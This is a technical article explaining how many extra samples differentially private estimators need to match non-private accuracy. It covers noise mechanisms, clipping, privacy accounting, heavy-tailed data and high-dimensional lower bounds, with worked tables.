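# How many training samples differentially private models need to match non-private accuracy, and why the gap closes with more data

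## Differential privacy and what it means to match a non-private model

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical condition on computations that use personal data. It requires that each possible output stay almost equally likely if any one person's data is swapped for another's. Statistical agencies use it to publish averages and counts, and machine-learning engineers use it to train models on medical records, messages and other sensitive data. The usual way to meet the condition is to add random noise, which makes results less accurate, so a private analysis needs more data than a non-private one to reach the same accuracy.

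Simpler protections have a poor record. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers can identify people in "anonymised" data by linking it to outside sources, and that generative models can memorise and reproduce details of their training data. According to NIST, the US standards institute, large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have deployed differential privacy. NIST finalised guidelines in 2025 for judging claims about it.

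Differential privacy limits the difference between the risk to a person when their data is in the dataset and the risk to the same person when it is not. It does not guarantee that a published statistic will teach an attacker nothing new about anybody. Dwork and Smith (2009), in *Differential Privacy for Statistics*, use an example to explain why that guarantee is impossible. Suppose an attacker knows that a certain woman is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Any database that gives the average height of Lithuanian women then reveals her height, even if she was never in it.

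### The definition

Let x and x′ be two datasets that are identical except for one record, and let M be a randomised algorithm, for example a program that computes an average and adds noise to it. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(x′) ∈ S) + δ.

The probabilities are over M's random choices only, with the data held fixed. S can be any event an observer might care about, such as "the published average is above 40" or "the trained model completes this sentence with a real phone number". Since x and x′ can be swapped, the bound limits decreases in probability as well as increases.

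ε (epsilon) limits how much the two probabilities can differ through the factor e^ε, which is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 at ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. Dwork and Smith had values like 0.01 or 0.1 in mind, "or in some cases, ln 2 or ln 3" (factors of two and three), and they regarded the choice as a social question. For example, if an attacker knows every record except Alice's and gives her a 1% chance of having some illness, no output can raise that estimate above about 2.7% when ε = 1 and δ = 0.

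The number δ (delta) is an allowance for failure, and it should be far below 1/n, where n is the number of people in the dataset. An algorithm that published each person's full record with probability δ, and otherwise published nothing, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. If δ were 1/n, it would expose one person on average. When δ = 0, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy. Together, ε and δ are called the privacy budget.

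The meaning of ε depends on how x and x′ may differ and on the privacy unit. Some authors let x and x′ differ by the replacement of a record, others by the addition or removal of one. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a guarantee of ε for additions and removals becomes one of 2ε for replacements, as Dwork, McSherry and colleagues note in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2016), an updated text of the 2006 paper that introduced the definition. The privacy unit is what counts as one record, such as a row, a text sequence, or everything one person contributed. If an algorithm protects single rows with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, someone with ten rows in the data has a guarantee of only ε = 5.

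Accuracy also depends on who adds the noise. In the central model, a trusted party holds the raw data and adds noise to the result. In the local model, each person adds noise before sending anything. This requires no trust, but according to *One-Shot Coding and Applications* (2025), it rules out the much more accurate algorithms that the central model permits.

### Sensitivity, noise and clipping

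How much noise a computation needs depends on its sensitivity, the most that one person's data can change the result. For a function f with a single number as output,

Δ = max |f(x) − f(x′)|,

where the maximum runs over all pairs of datasets that differ in one record. Take the average age of 1,000 people, all between 0 and 100 years old. Replacing one of them moves the average by at most 100/1,000 = 0.1 years, so Δ = 0.1. In general the average of n values between a and b has sensitivity (b − a)/n.

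The Laplace mechanism computes f(x) and adds a random number y whose probability density is proportional to exp(−ε|y|/Δ). This is private because changing a record shifts the centre of the output's density by at most Δ, which changes the density at any point by a factor of at most exp(ε·Δ/Δ) = e^ε. The standard deviation of the noise is √2·Δ/ε, which is 0.14 years for the average age at ε = 1.

The Gaussian mechanism instead adds noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a result with many components, it measures sensitivity by the Euclidean length of the change. Normal tails fall so fast that the ratio between two slightly shifted curves grows without limit far from the centre. No finite ε bounds this ratio everywhere, so the Gaussian mechanism always needs a δ above zero to allow for the unlikely outcomes where the bound fails.

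Unlike ages, incomes and the gradients used to train a neural network have no natural limit, so one record could change their average by any amount, and no finite noise would hide it. Clipping prevents this by capping each value before averaging. *A Bias-Accuracy-Privacy Trilemma for Statistical Estimation* (Kamath, Mouzakis and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard method, which replaces each value X with min(max(X, a), b), averages the n clipped values, and adds Laplace noise of scale (b − a)/(εn). The scale is the noise's standard deviation divided by √2.

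Clipping also introduces error. Suppose 990 people earn $50,000 and ten earn $1 million, so the average income is $59,500. Clipping at $200,000 lowers the average to $51,500, an error of $8,000 before any noise is added. Clipping at $1 million avoids this error but requires five times as much noise. At ε = 1, the wider range is better because its noise has a standard deviation of only about $1,400. At ε = 0.1, that figure rises to about $14,000, and the narrower range is better, with a typical total error of about $8,500. More people would reduce the noise in both cases, but the $8,000 error would remain unless the analyst also widened the range. Kamath and colleagues prove that some such trade-off is unavoidable for arbitrary distributions, since no algorithm can have low bias, low error and low privacy loss at once.

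### One budget for many steps

Most analyses use the data more than once, and training a neural network can use it thousands of times. Each noisy result reveals a little, and someone who asked the same question often enough could average the noise away, so all the steps must share one privacy budget. In the simplest accounting the ε values add up, so k steps with ε each use kε in total. *Benchmarking the Utility of Privacy-Preserving Cox Regression Under Data-Driven Clipping Bounds* (2026) uses this accounting and gives each of its q variables an equal share ε/q of the total. Further processing of the released numbers cannot weaken the guarantee, provided it never uses the raw data again.

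Simple addition overestimates the privacy loss when there are many steps, because it assumes that every step goes as badly as possible for the same person. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes the usual fix, software called a privacy accountant, which tracks the loss in a form that adds up more tightly and converts it to (ε, δ) only at the end. One such form is zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which Bun and Steinke (2016) define in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* using a single number, ρ (rho), that adds up over steps. Each step with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ adds ρ = Δ²/(2σ²). For any chosen δ, a total of ρ converts to an (ε, δ) guarantee with ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

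For example, ρ = 0.02 and δ = 10⁻⁵ give ε ≈ 0.98. Suppose an analyst has roughly this budget and wants to release 100 numbers, each with sensitivity Δ. With Laplace noise and simple addition of the ε values, each release gets ε = 0.01 and noise with a standard deviation of 141Δ. With Gaussian noise and zCDP, each release gets ρ = 0.0002 and a standard deviation of 50Δ. Most of this reduction comes from the accounting, since Laplace noise with zCDP accounting would have a standard deviation of about 71Δ. For a single release, the Laplace mechanism is more accurate, with a standard deviation of 1.4Δ against 5Δ for the Gaussian.

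### Sampling error and privacy error

Even without privacy, an average over 1,000 people differs from the average over the whole population. This difference is called sampling error, and every estimate from a finite sample has it. Privacy error is the additional error from clipping and noise. *A Primer on Private Statistics* (2020) notes that work in private statistics has tended to aim either for accurate answers about the dataset itself or for accurate answers about the population it was drawn from. Trained models are meant to perform well on new cases, so the population is the relevant target.

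For an average the two errors combine neatly. The noise has mean zero and is independent of the data, so the squared errors add. If ages in the population have a standard deviation of 20 years, the sampling part of the expected squared error for 1,000 people is 20²/1,000 = 0.40. The Laplace noise at ε = 1 contributes 2·(0.1)² = 0.02. The typical error rises from 0.63 years to 0.65, which few users would notice. At ε = 0.1 the noise contributes 2.0, five times the sampling part, and the typical error is 1.55 years. (Clipping bias, where there is any, enters as a further squared term.)

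### Three meanings of "match"

Claims that a private model matches a non-private one can mean different things. The loosest is that the absolute gap, the private error minus the non-private error on datasets of the same size, is below some tolerance, such as one percentage point of test accuracy. Practitioners mostly care about this gap, and an experiment can measure it directly.

Theorists often ask for a stronger match, in which the ratio of private to non-private error tends to 1 as the dataset grows. Dwork and Smith report that every "well behaved" parametric model (a distribution described by a fixed list of unknown numbers, such as a bell curve with unknown centre) has a private estimator with mean squared error (1 + o(1))/(n·I(θ)). Here n is the number of samples, the Fisher information I(θ) measures how much one sample reveals about the unknown θ, and o(1) is a term that vanishes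 as n grows. Even estimators with no privacy constraint cannot do better in the limit, so the relative increase in error from privacy vanishes as n grows.

Private and non-private methods can also be compared by fixing the accuracy and counting the samples each method needs to reach it, known as its sample complexity. In this sense, a private method matches a non-private one if the ratio of their sample complexities tends to 1. The private method may still need thousands of extra samples, provided they become a negligible share of the total. *Statistical Inference in the Differential Privacy Model* (2021) gives the example of estimating entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a distribution is. With k possible categories, the non-private sample complexity grows like k/log k. Privacy adds a number of samples close to linear in 1/(αε), where α is the permitted error, and this addition is tiny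 by comparison when there are many categories.

The absolute gap can close while both ratios stay well above 1. Suppose the typical non-private error is 1/√n and the typical private error is 1.5/√n:

| Samples (n) | Non-private error | Private error | Gap | Ratio of errors | Samples the private method needs for the non-private error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0150 | 0.0050 | 1.5 | 22,500 |
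| 250,000 | 0.0020 | 0.0030 | 0.0010 | 1.5 | 562,500 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.00075 | 0.00025 | 1.5 | 9,000,000 |

With a tolerance of 0.001, the private method matches the non-private one from 250,000 samples onwards. But its error is always 50% larger, and it needs 2.25 times as much data to reach the same error, so someone who pays for each sample would not call this a match.

Real problems can behave this way, such as estimating the mean of data that may contain extreme values. *Private Mean Estimation of Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Kamath, Singhal and Ullman, 2020) shows that when only a bound on the variance is known, the number of samples needed for error α grows like 1/α² + 1/(α²ε). Both terms grow at the same rate as α shrinks, so the ratio of private to non-private sample sizes settles near 1 + 1/ε, ignoring constant factors. At ε = 0.8 that is 2.25, as in the table.

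The ratio of errors can also mislead because many prediction tasks have an error floor that no amount of data removes. If we add a floor of 0.05 to both columns of errors in the table, the errors at 4,000,000 samples become 0.0505 and 0.05075, a ratio of 1.005, although the private method still needs 2.25 times the data to come equally close to the floor. Theorists avoid this problem by comparing excess risk, which is how much worse a trained model's expected loss is than that of the best model of its kind. Reports on neural networks usually give plain test accuracy, which includes the effect of the floor. A small difference in error can also correspond to a large difference in data when error falls slowly. If error falls like 1/√n, a private error 10% above the non-private one takes 21% more data to make up, but if error falls like n^(−0.1), it takes about 2.6 times the data.

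The number of samples a private model needs depends on the privacy budget (ε, δ), the privacy unit and what counts as a match. Once these are fixed, we can ask how many samples bring the private error within a chosen tolerance of the non-private error, and whether the extra samples shrink to a negligible share of the dataset as it grows or remain a fixed multiple of it.

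## One average: privacy error shrinks faster than sampling error

The simplest case is a yes/no question. Suppose a health agency wants to know what share p of a population has had an infection. It asks n randomly chosen people, averages their answers (1 for yes, 0 for no), adds Laplace noise and publishes the result. The number n is public, as *A Primer on Private Statistics* also assumes, so only the answers need protection.

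Even without noise, the sample share differs from p by chance, with variance p(1−p)/n. Changing one person's answer moves the sample share by 1/n, so the Laplace noise has scale 1/(εn) and variance 2/(ε²n²). As in the earlier example of ages, the variances add:

variance of the published share = p(1−p)/n + 2/(ε²n²).

Taking square roots gives the standard error (the typical size of the error), which is √(p(1−p))/√n from sampling and √2/(εn) from privacy noise. With four times as many people, the sampling error halves and the privacy error falls to a quarter.

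One person can change the number of yes answers by only one, however many people answer, so the noise that hides one person has the same size in any survey. That size is √2/ε, or about 14 people at ε = 0.1. The sampling error in the number of yes answers grows with the survey. If half the population would say yes, the number typically misses its expected value by 16 people when n is 1,000 and by 500 when n is a million. Dividing by n gives the errors in the share. As n rises from 1,000 to a million, the sampling error falls from 1.6 percentage points to 0.05, while the privacy error falls from 1.4 points to 0.0014.

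The two errors are equal when n = 2/(ε²p(1−p)), which is 8/ε² if p = 0.5. That is 8 people at ε = 1, 800 at ε = 0.1 and 80,000 at ε = 0.01. For p = 0.5, the privacy error is smaller than the sampling error when ε is above about 2.8/√n, or 0.09 for a thousand people and 0.003 for a million. An agency with a growing dataset can therefore also strengthen privacy. If it lowers ε in proportion to 1/√n, the ratio of the two errors stays fixed, and if it lowers ε more slowly, the privacy error still shrinks relative to the sampling error.

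### Why no method can beat 1/(nε)

No method can improve on the privacy error of Laplace noise by more than a constant factor. Lalanne, Garivier and Gribonval (2022) prove this for pure differential privacy in *On the Statistical Complexity of Estimation and Testing under Privacy Constraints*. Suppose the share of yes answers is 1/2 in one population and 1/2 + 1/(nε) in another. Each of the n people surveyed gets a random number between 0 and 1. In the first population, a person says yes if their number is below 1/2, and in the second, if it is below 1/2 + 1/(nε). The two surveys then differ only in the answers of people whose numbers fall between 1/2 and 1/2 + 1/(nε), and on average there are n · 1/(nε) = 1/ε of them.

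Changing one answer alters the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, so changing 1/ε answers alters it by a factor of at most about e. A private method must therefore behave similarly on two surveys that differ in that many answers, and for at least one of the two populations surveyed, its estimate will often be off by at least half the gap between their averages. This gives a squared error of at least 1/(8e·n²ε²) when n is at least 2/ε. The paper omits the e from its stated bound, although its derivation produces it. Laplace noise has a squared error of 2/(n²ε²), which is larger by a constant factor but falls at the same rate.

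The private estimate catches up here only because sampling error shrinks slowly. Lalanne and colleagues contrast the yes/no case with finding the end points of an interval from numbers spread evenly over it. Without privacy, the smallest and largest observations already lie within about 1/n of the end points. Sampling error in this task shrinks at least as fast as privacy error, so privacy makes the result worse at every sample size.

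### The number of extra samples

Now fix the accuracy and solve for n. If the agency wants a standard error of α, it needs p(1−p)/n + 2/(ε²n²) = α². Without noise the answer would be n₀ = p(1−p)/α². With noise, the equation is quadratic in n, and its solution is

n = (n₀/2) · (1 + √(1 + 8α²/(ε²p²(1−p)²))).

A more useful form of the same result gives the extra samples:

n − n₀ = 2/(ε²p(1−p)) · (n₀/n).

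As the agency asks for more accuracy, n₀/n rises towards 1, so the number of extra samples rises towards 2/(ε²p(1−p)) and never exceeds it. At p = 0.5 the ceiling is 8/ε². For ε = 0.1, that means 800 people:

| Target standard error | Non-private n | Private n | Extra samples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 337 | 237 | 3.37 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 3,137 | 637 | 1.25 |
| 0.001 | 250,000 | 250,797 | 797 | 1.003 |

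The rough estimate needs the fewest extra samples but the largest increase relative to its original size. A survey that needs 100 people without privacy needs more than three times as many with it, while a survey of 250,000 needs 0.3% more. At ε = 1, the 100-person survey needs only about 107 people.

The ceiling depends on p. If 1% of people would say yes, p(1−p) is 0.0099 and the ceiling at ε = 0.1 is about 20,000 rather than 800. For a standard error of 0.001, the agency needs 9,900 people without privacy and about 19,900 with it. Sampling error is smaller when nearly everyone would say "no", but the privacy noise doesn't depend on p.

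The ceiling also depends on the kind of noise. For a single release at ε ≈ 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the Gaussian noise described earlier has a standard deviation of about 5 times the sensitivity, compared with 1.4 times for Laplace noise, which raises the ceiling at p = 0.5 from 8 extra people to 100. There is a ceiling for any noise whose size on the count does not depend on n.

### What a wide range costs

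The same calculation covers any quantity that lies in an interval of width R. One person can move the average by R/n, so if the values have standard deviation s, the squared error is s²/n + 2R²/(ε²n²), and the number of extra samples approaches

2R²/(ε²s²).

For yes/no answers with p = 0.5, R is 1 and s is 0.5, which again gives 8/ε² extra samples. Ages between 0 and 100 with a standard deviation of 20 years give 50/ε². For incomes, if an analyst allows for anything from zero to $10 million and the standard deviation is about $65,000, the range is more than 150 standard deviations wide. The number of extra samples approaches 47,000 at ε = 1 and 4.7 million at ε = 0.1.

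Karwa and Vadhan (2017) warn in *Finite Sample Differentially Private Confidence Intervals* that "it is misleading to look only at the dependence on n". The privacy noise falls as 1/n and the sampling error as 1/√n, so the noise becomes negligible by comparison as n grows. But this happens only once n is much larger than (B/(εs))², where the data lie between −B and B and have standard deviation s.

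*Convergence Rates for Differentially Private Statistical Estimation* (Chaudhuri and Hsu, 2012) shows that replacing the crude method of adding noise for the full range would not remove this privacy error. The paper uses gross error sensitivity, a concept from robust statistics, the study of estimates that withstand outliers. It is the furthest an estimate can move, per unit of population changed, when a tiny fraction of the population switches to the most damaging possible value. For the mean of values between 0 and a, it is at least a/2, because one end of the interval is always at least that far from the mean.

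Their theorem shows that, for every population and every private method, the expected error is at least a constant times the gross error sensitivity divided by εn, either on that population or on one of its close neighbours. These neighbours differ from the population in a fraction of about 1/(εn) of their members. The theorem has to include them because a method that ignored the data and always printed $59,500 would be perfectly private, and perfectly accurate for any population whose average income was $59,500. For means on [0, a], the theorem implies that a private method's error can exceed the sampling error until n reaches the order of a²/(ε²s²), the same quantity as in the formula above. An analyst who wants good answers for every population on a wider interval therefore needs more samples.

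There are two ways to reduce the privacy error. One is to estimate something other than the mean, such as the median. The median has a small gross error sensitivity when plenty of people are near the middle, since moving a few people to an extreme value hardly shifts it. For evenly spread data of fixed width and unknown centre, Chaudhuri and Hsu construct a private median whose error is the sum of the sampling error, a term of order 1/(εn), and a term that depends on the range but shrinks faster than any inverse power of n. For incomes, the median may be more informative than the mean, but it doesn't help someone who needs a total, such as a tax authority.

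The other way is to clip, and accept some bias in exchange for less noise.

### Choosing the clipping range

How far to clip depends on the number of people. Suppose incomes follow a lognormal distribution (their logarithms follow a bell curve) with a median of $50,000 and a standard deviation of 0.8 on the log scale. The mean is then about $68,900 and the standard deviation about $65,200. Clipping incomes at $200,000 lowers the mean by about $3,770, at $500,000 by $300, and at $1 million by $21. The table combines this bias with the Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 (as the square root of the sum of squares) and compares the result with the sampling error of an ordinary average.

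| People | Sampling error | Privacy error, cap $200,000 | Privacy error, cap $500,000 | Privacy error, cap $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2,060 | $4,710 | $7,080 | $14,140 |
| 10,000 | $650 | $3,780 | $770 | $1,410 |
| 100,000 | $210 | $3,770 | $310 | $140 |
| 1,000,000 | $65 | $3,770 | $300 | $25 |

The best of the three caps is $200,000 for a thousand people, $500,000 for ten thousand and $1 million for a hundred thousand or more. An analyst who keeps the cap at $200,000 gets no benefit from the last 990,000 people, because the bias from the cap does not shrink as the sample grows. With the best cap in each row, the privacy error falls from more than twice the sampling error to less than half of it.

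Raising the cap by one dollar adds about 1/ε dollars of noise to the total income and reduces the clipping error in that total by one dollar for every person above the cap, so the two effects balance when about 1/ε people are above it. At ε = 0.1 that is ten people, whether the dataset has a thousand records or a million. In the lognormal example, the cap that leaves ten people above it is about $320,000 for a thousand people and $980,000 for a hundred thousand, which agrees with the table. Kamath and colleagues describe the cap the same way in their work on heavy-tailed means, as one that removes about 1/ε points.

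The analyst cannot look up the tenth-highest income and clip there, because the size of the noise would then depend on one person's record and could reveal it, so the search for the cap has to be private too. *Universal Private Estimators* (2021) describes a method that needs no range in advance. It finds a range that fits a random subsample of about εn points, then clips the whole dataset to that range. A range that just covers εn typical points leaves out roughly one in every εn points, or about 1/ε points in the full dataset, which gives the balance described above.

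Kamath and colleagues, in their work on the trilemma between bias, accuracy and privacy, emphasise that combining private averages does not remove bias they share in the same direction. If fifty regional offices each publish a private average and someone combines them, the independent noise largely cancels, but the clipping bias remains because clipping lowered every office's figure. This bias comes from asymmetry in the data. When a distribution is symmetric around its mean, as a bell curve is, clipping can remove equal amounts from both sides, and Kamath and colleagues construct an unbiased private estimate for that case. Their method needs δ > 0, and they prove that with δ = 0 no unbiased private estimate of a mean exists, even for bell-curve data. The method does not cover incomes, hospital bills or file sizes, which all have one long tail.

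### When the range is unknown

Karwa and Vadhan solve the range problem for bell-curve data with standard deviation σ. Their algorithm assumes only that the mean lies between −B and B, where B can be enormous. It cuts this interval into bins about σ wide, counts the people in each bin, adds noise to the counts and picks the bin with the highest noisy count. Most of the data lie within a few σ of the mean, so this bin contains the mean or is next to the bin that does. The algorithm then widens the bin by a multiple of σ√(ln n) on both sides and clips the data to the resulting interval, which rarely changes any value. Finally, it averages the clipped data and adds Laplace noise scaled to this much narrower interval.

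The search needs a number of samples of order ln(B/σ)/ε. Suppose we know only that the mean is between minus one million and one million, and σ is 20. Clipping to the whole interval would require up to 2·10¹⁰/ε² extra samples by the formula above, while the search needs a constant times 11/ε. If δ is above zero, the search needs at most order ln(1/δ)/ε samples, even if B is infinite. If σ is also unknown, the algorithm first estimates it by sorting the differences between pairs of people's values, which do not depend on the mean, into bins that double in width.

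Chaudhuri and Hsu prove that some dependence on B is unavoidable when δ = 0. Two datasets of n people differ in at most n records, so any set of outputs that has probability one half for one dataset has probability at least e^(−εn)/2 for every other. If the possible range were divided into more than e^(εn) + 1 intervals and a private method usually placed each dataset in the correct one, then for any one dataset the wrong intervals would together receive more than half of the probability, which is a contradiction. A method therefore needs at least about ln(range/error)/ε samples to locate the answer. This minimum grows logarithmically with the range, so multiplying the range by a thousand adds only about 7/ε samples.

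After the search, Karwa and Vadhan's method gives a confidence interval whose length is the non-private length, 2σz/√n (where z is the usual multiplier, 1.96 for 95% coverage), plus a term of order σ/(εn) times a power of ln n. Because this term adds to the length itself rather than to its square, the number of extra samples needed for an equally short interval is no longer bounded. It grows roughly like √n/ε, apart from powers of ln n, which is still a vanishing share of n. Karwa and Vadhan point out that the main term contains n, not εn, contrary to a common belief that privacy multiplies the required sample size by 1/ε. They also prove that any private interval must have length at least of order σ/(εn), which leaves open whether a private interval could be exactly as short as the non-private one when n is very large.

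In practice the gap closes more slowly than these formulas suggest, because they omit constant factors. In Karwa and Vadhan's early experiments, datasets of a few thousand people seemed to need a different approach to keep the private interval at most twice as long as the usual one.

### Heavy tails

Bell curves have so few extreme values that clipping adds almost no error. Many real quantities have heavier tails, meaning that very large values are rare but not negligible. Statisticians describe how heavy a tail is by how many of the distribution's moments are finite, and more finite moments mean a lighter tail. The k-th moment is the average of |X − μ|^k, where μ is the mean. A heavy-tailed distribution may have a finite second moment (its variance) but an infinite fourth moment.

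Without privacy, the higher moments do not matter for the order of the sample size. If the variance is at most 1, about 1/α² samples give an error of α, whatever the tail does beyond that. With privacy they matter a great deal. Suppose that the k-th moment is at most 1, and clip all values at a distance c from the mean. The clipping bias is at most about 1/c^(k−1), since a value can lie far beyond c only rarely if its k-th power is to average 1. To keep the bias below α, choose c = α^(−1/(k−1)). The noise is of order c/(εn), and keeping this below α requires n of order c/(εα), which is 1/(ε α^(k/(k−1))). Kamath and colleagues prove that a sample of order

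1/α² + 1/(ε α^(k/(k−1)))

is enough, apart from the logarithmic cost of finding the range, and that no private method can do better in the worst case. The ratio of the privacy requirement to the sampling requirement is α^((k−2)/(k−1))/ε. At ε = 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, it comes to:

| Finite moments (k) | Error 0.1 | Error 0.01 | Error 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.32 |
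| 4 | 2.2 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| all, bounded data | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

With only a finite variance, the ratio stays at 1/ε at every accuracy, which is the fixed multiple described in the previous section.

The 1/(εα) in the bottom row is the number of samples that brings the noise alone down to α, so it can grow as α shrinks even though the number of extra samples for yes/no answers stays constant. When sampling error alone requires far more people than that, the noise adds very little to the squared error, and a small increase in n makes up for it. The same reasoning works for heavy tails. With the best cap, the squared error is of order 1/n + 1/(nε)^(2−2/k), and for k above 2 the number of extra samples grows like n^(2/k)/ε^(2−2/k). For k = 4 and ε = 0.1 that is about 32√n, or 32,000 extra people (3%) on top of a million and 320,000 (0.3%) on top of a hundred million.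 At k = 2 the number of extra samples grows in proportion to n.

The proof that this is unavoidable compares two simple populations, such as the customers of two insurers. At the first insurer, nobody ever makes a claim. At the second, one customer in 10,000 makes a claim of 100 units, so the average is 0.01 and the variance is about 1. Any method that estimates the average to within less than 0.005 can tell the two insurers apart. Without privacy, a single claim is enough to identify the second insurer, and a sample of some tens of thousands of its customers will almost certainly contain one. A private method cannot react strongly to a single record. It needs about 1/ε claims before its output can change reliably, so at ε = 0.1 it needs roughly ten times as many customers. For a smaller error of 0.001, the hard case is one customer in a million making a claim of 1,000 units, and the private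 method still needs roughly ten times as many customers as the non-private one.

The hard population changes with the target accuracy, which limits how far the result applies to a particular dataset. For any fixed population with finite variance, an analyst could in principle raise the cap slightly more slowly than √n, and both the bias and the noise would eventually become negligible compared with the sampling error. But how slowly to raise it depends on the population's tail, so no single schedule works for every population. The factor of 1/ε comes from requiring a guarantee that holds for all populations with a given variance at the actual sample size.

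A private estimate has a larger error if it must also have low bias. In the trilemma work of Kamath and colleagues, a private estimate with bias β has a squared error of order 1/n + β² + 1/(n²ε²β²) when only the variance is bounded. This is smallest when β² = 1/(εn), which makes the error about 1/ε times the squared sampling error. If an agency wants the bias to be only a tenth of the sampling error, so that it can safely combine many estimates, β² is 0.01/n and the last term becomes 100/(ε²n). At ε = 0.1 that is 10,000 times the squared sampling error, up to constants, instead of ten times.

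Barber and Duchi had already found that privacy makes the higher moments matter in *Privacy and Statistical Risk* (2014), where the non-private error is of the same order for every k from 2 upwards and the private error is not. A more recent result shows when the higher moments begin to help. Lowy (2026), in *Optimal User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization and Mean Estimation with Heavy Tails*, allows each person to contribute several records, but for a single average with one record per person his formula simplifies. Let G₂ be the standard deviation and G_k the k-th root of the k-th moment. Up to logarithmic factors, the privacy error caused by rare large values is the smaller of

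G₂/(nε)^(1/2) and G_k/(nε)^(1−1/k).

In a small sample the expression with G₂ is the smaller one, and the privacy error falls as 1/√n, the same rate as the sampling error. It starts to fall faster when nε exceeds (G_k/G₂)^(2k/(k−2)). For k = 4 this threshold is the kurtosis, a common measure of tail weight equal to the fourth moment divided by the squared variance. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and the lognormal incomes above have about 34, so at ε = 0.1 the privacy error starts to fall faster than the sampling error after a few hundred people. With a kurtosis of 10,000, which is plausible for insurance claims or donations, this would take about 100,000 people. Researchers with a sample of 20,000 would see a nearly constant ratio between the two errors and might wrongly conclude that more data does not help close the gap.

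The same exponents govern the fitting of some models. In stochastic convex optimisation, an analyst looks for the parameters that minimise an average loss over the population, where the loss has a single valley, as in linear regression. The gradient of that average loss is itself an average over people, so heavy tails in the data become heavy tails in the gradients. Lowy (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Pure ε-Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails*, finds the best possible excess risk for δ = 0, up to logarithmic factors:

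G₂D/√n + G_kD·(d/(nε))^(1−1/k).

Here D is the diameter of the set of allowed parameters, d is the number of parameters, and G₂ and G_k now measure the size of the gradients. If k is 2, both terms fall as 1/√n, so the private model never closes the gap in relative excess risk. If k is larger, the privacy term falls faster, and with d = 1 the exponents are the same as for a mean. Clipping gradients is not the best approach when δ = 0. Lowy's algorithm instead replaces each person's loss with a version whose slope never exceeds a chosen limit, which works like the income cap.

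Regression needs data with more finite moments than a plain average does for the privacy term to fall faster than the sampling term. With squared loss, the gradient grows with the square of a person's features, so two finite moments for the gradient require four for the features. The features must therefore have more than four finite moments, whereas the data in a plain average need only more than two.

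## Many parameters: how dimension raises the sample size

Most analyses publish more than one number. Suppose the health agency asks each person d yes/no questions, codes every answer as 1 or −1, and publishes the average answer to each question. If about half the population would say yes to each question, each answer has a variance of about 1.

Replacing one person can move each average by 2/n, and it can move all of them at once. The whole vector of averages then moves by a Euclidean length of up to √(d·(2/n)²) = 2√d/n. (The calculation in *A Primer on Private Statistics* uses √d/n, which gives only half the noise that this data requires.) The Gaussian mechanism adds noise scaled to this length to every coordinate. Under zCDP the noise variance is Δ²/(2ρ), or 2d/(ρn²) per coordinate. Adding up the d coordinates gives

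total squared error = d/n + 2d²/(ρn²).

The sampling part grows like d and the privacy part like d². The privacy part has one factor of d because the errors of d coordinates add up, and the other because the noise on each coordinate has to help hide a whole record. For small ε, ρ is about ε²/(4 ln(1/δ)), so the privacy part is of order d² ln(1/δ)/(ε²n²).

Dividing by d gives the squared error of a typical coordinate, α² = 1/n + 2d/(ρn²). This is the same quadratic as for a single yes/no question. If n₀ = 1/α² is the non-private sample size, then

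n − n₀ = (2d/ρ) · (n₀/n),

and the number of extra samples never exceeds 2d/ρ, which is roughly 8d·ln(1/δ)/ε². For d = 1,000, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ρ is about 0.0175 and the ceiling is about 114,500 people:

| Error per coordinate | Non-private n | Private n | Extra samples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 400 | 6,970 | 6,570 | 17.4 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 39,200 | 29,200 | 3.9 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,103,700 | 103,700 | 1.10 |
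| 0.0001 | 100,000,000 | 100,114,400 | 114,400 | 1.001 |

For larger datasets δ should be smaller, since 10⁻⁶ equals 1/n for a million people. At δ = 10⁻⁹ the ceiling rises to about 170,000.

The privacy error equals the sampling error when n = 2d/ρ, which at δ = 10⁻⁶ means about 115 people per coordinate. Whether privacy adds much error therefore depends on the number of people per coordinate. If a hospital group records ten new measurements for every thousand patients it adds, it always has 100 patients per measurement, so the privacy error stays slightly above the sampling error however large the group becomes.

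Most measurements, unlike yes/no answers, have no natural limit. *The Cost of Privacy* (Cai, Wang and Zhang, 2019) analyses a method that clips every coordinate to [−R, R], averages, and adds Gaussian noise. The number of extra samples grows with R². For bell-curve data with unit variance, clipping at R = 4 requires 16 times as many extra samples as R = 1, or 1.8 million in the example above. Clipping the length of each record instead requires far fewer. A record of 1,000 independent coordinates with mean zero and unit variance has a length close to √1,000 ≈ 31.6 and rarely above 34, so a cap of 34 requires only about a sixth more extra samples than R = 1.

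This works only if the data are centred near zero. *Privately Learning High-Dimensional Distributions* (Kamath, Li and colleagues, 2018) shows that finding a rough centre privately takes on the order of √(d·log B)/ε samples, up to further logarithms, where B bounds the mean's distance from zero. This is far fewer than the d/ε² samples needed to make the noise negligible.

### Why no algorithm avoids the cost

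Bun, Ullman and Vadhan (2013) proved in *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* that even a cleverer algorithm cannot, in general, add much less noise. Their proof uses fingerprinting codes, an idea from copyright protection. A film studio hides a different string of bits in each copy of a film. Pirates who pool their copies can find and tamper with the bits that differ, but any bit that is the same in all their copies stays the same in the pooled copy. A fingerprinting code is a set of strings that lets the studio identify at least one pirate from any pooled copy. The shortest known codes for n pirates have a length of about n², ignoring logarithmic factors.

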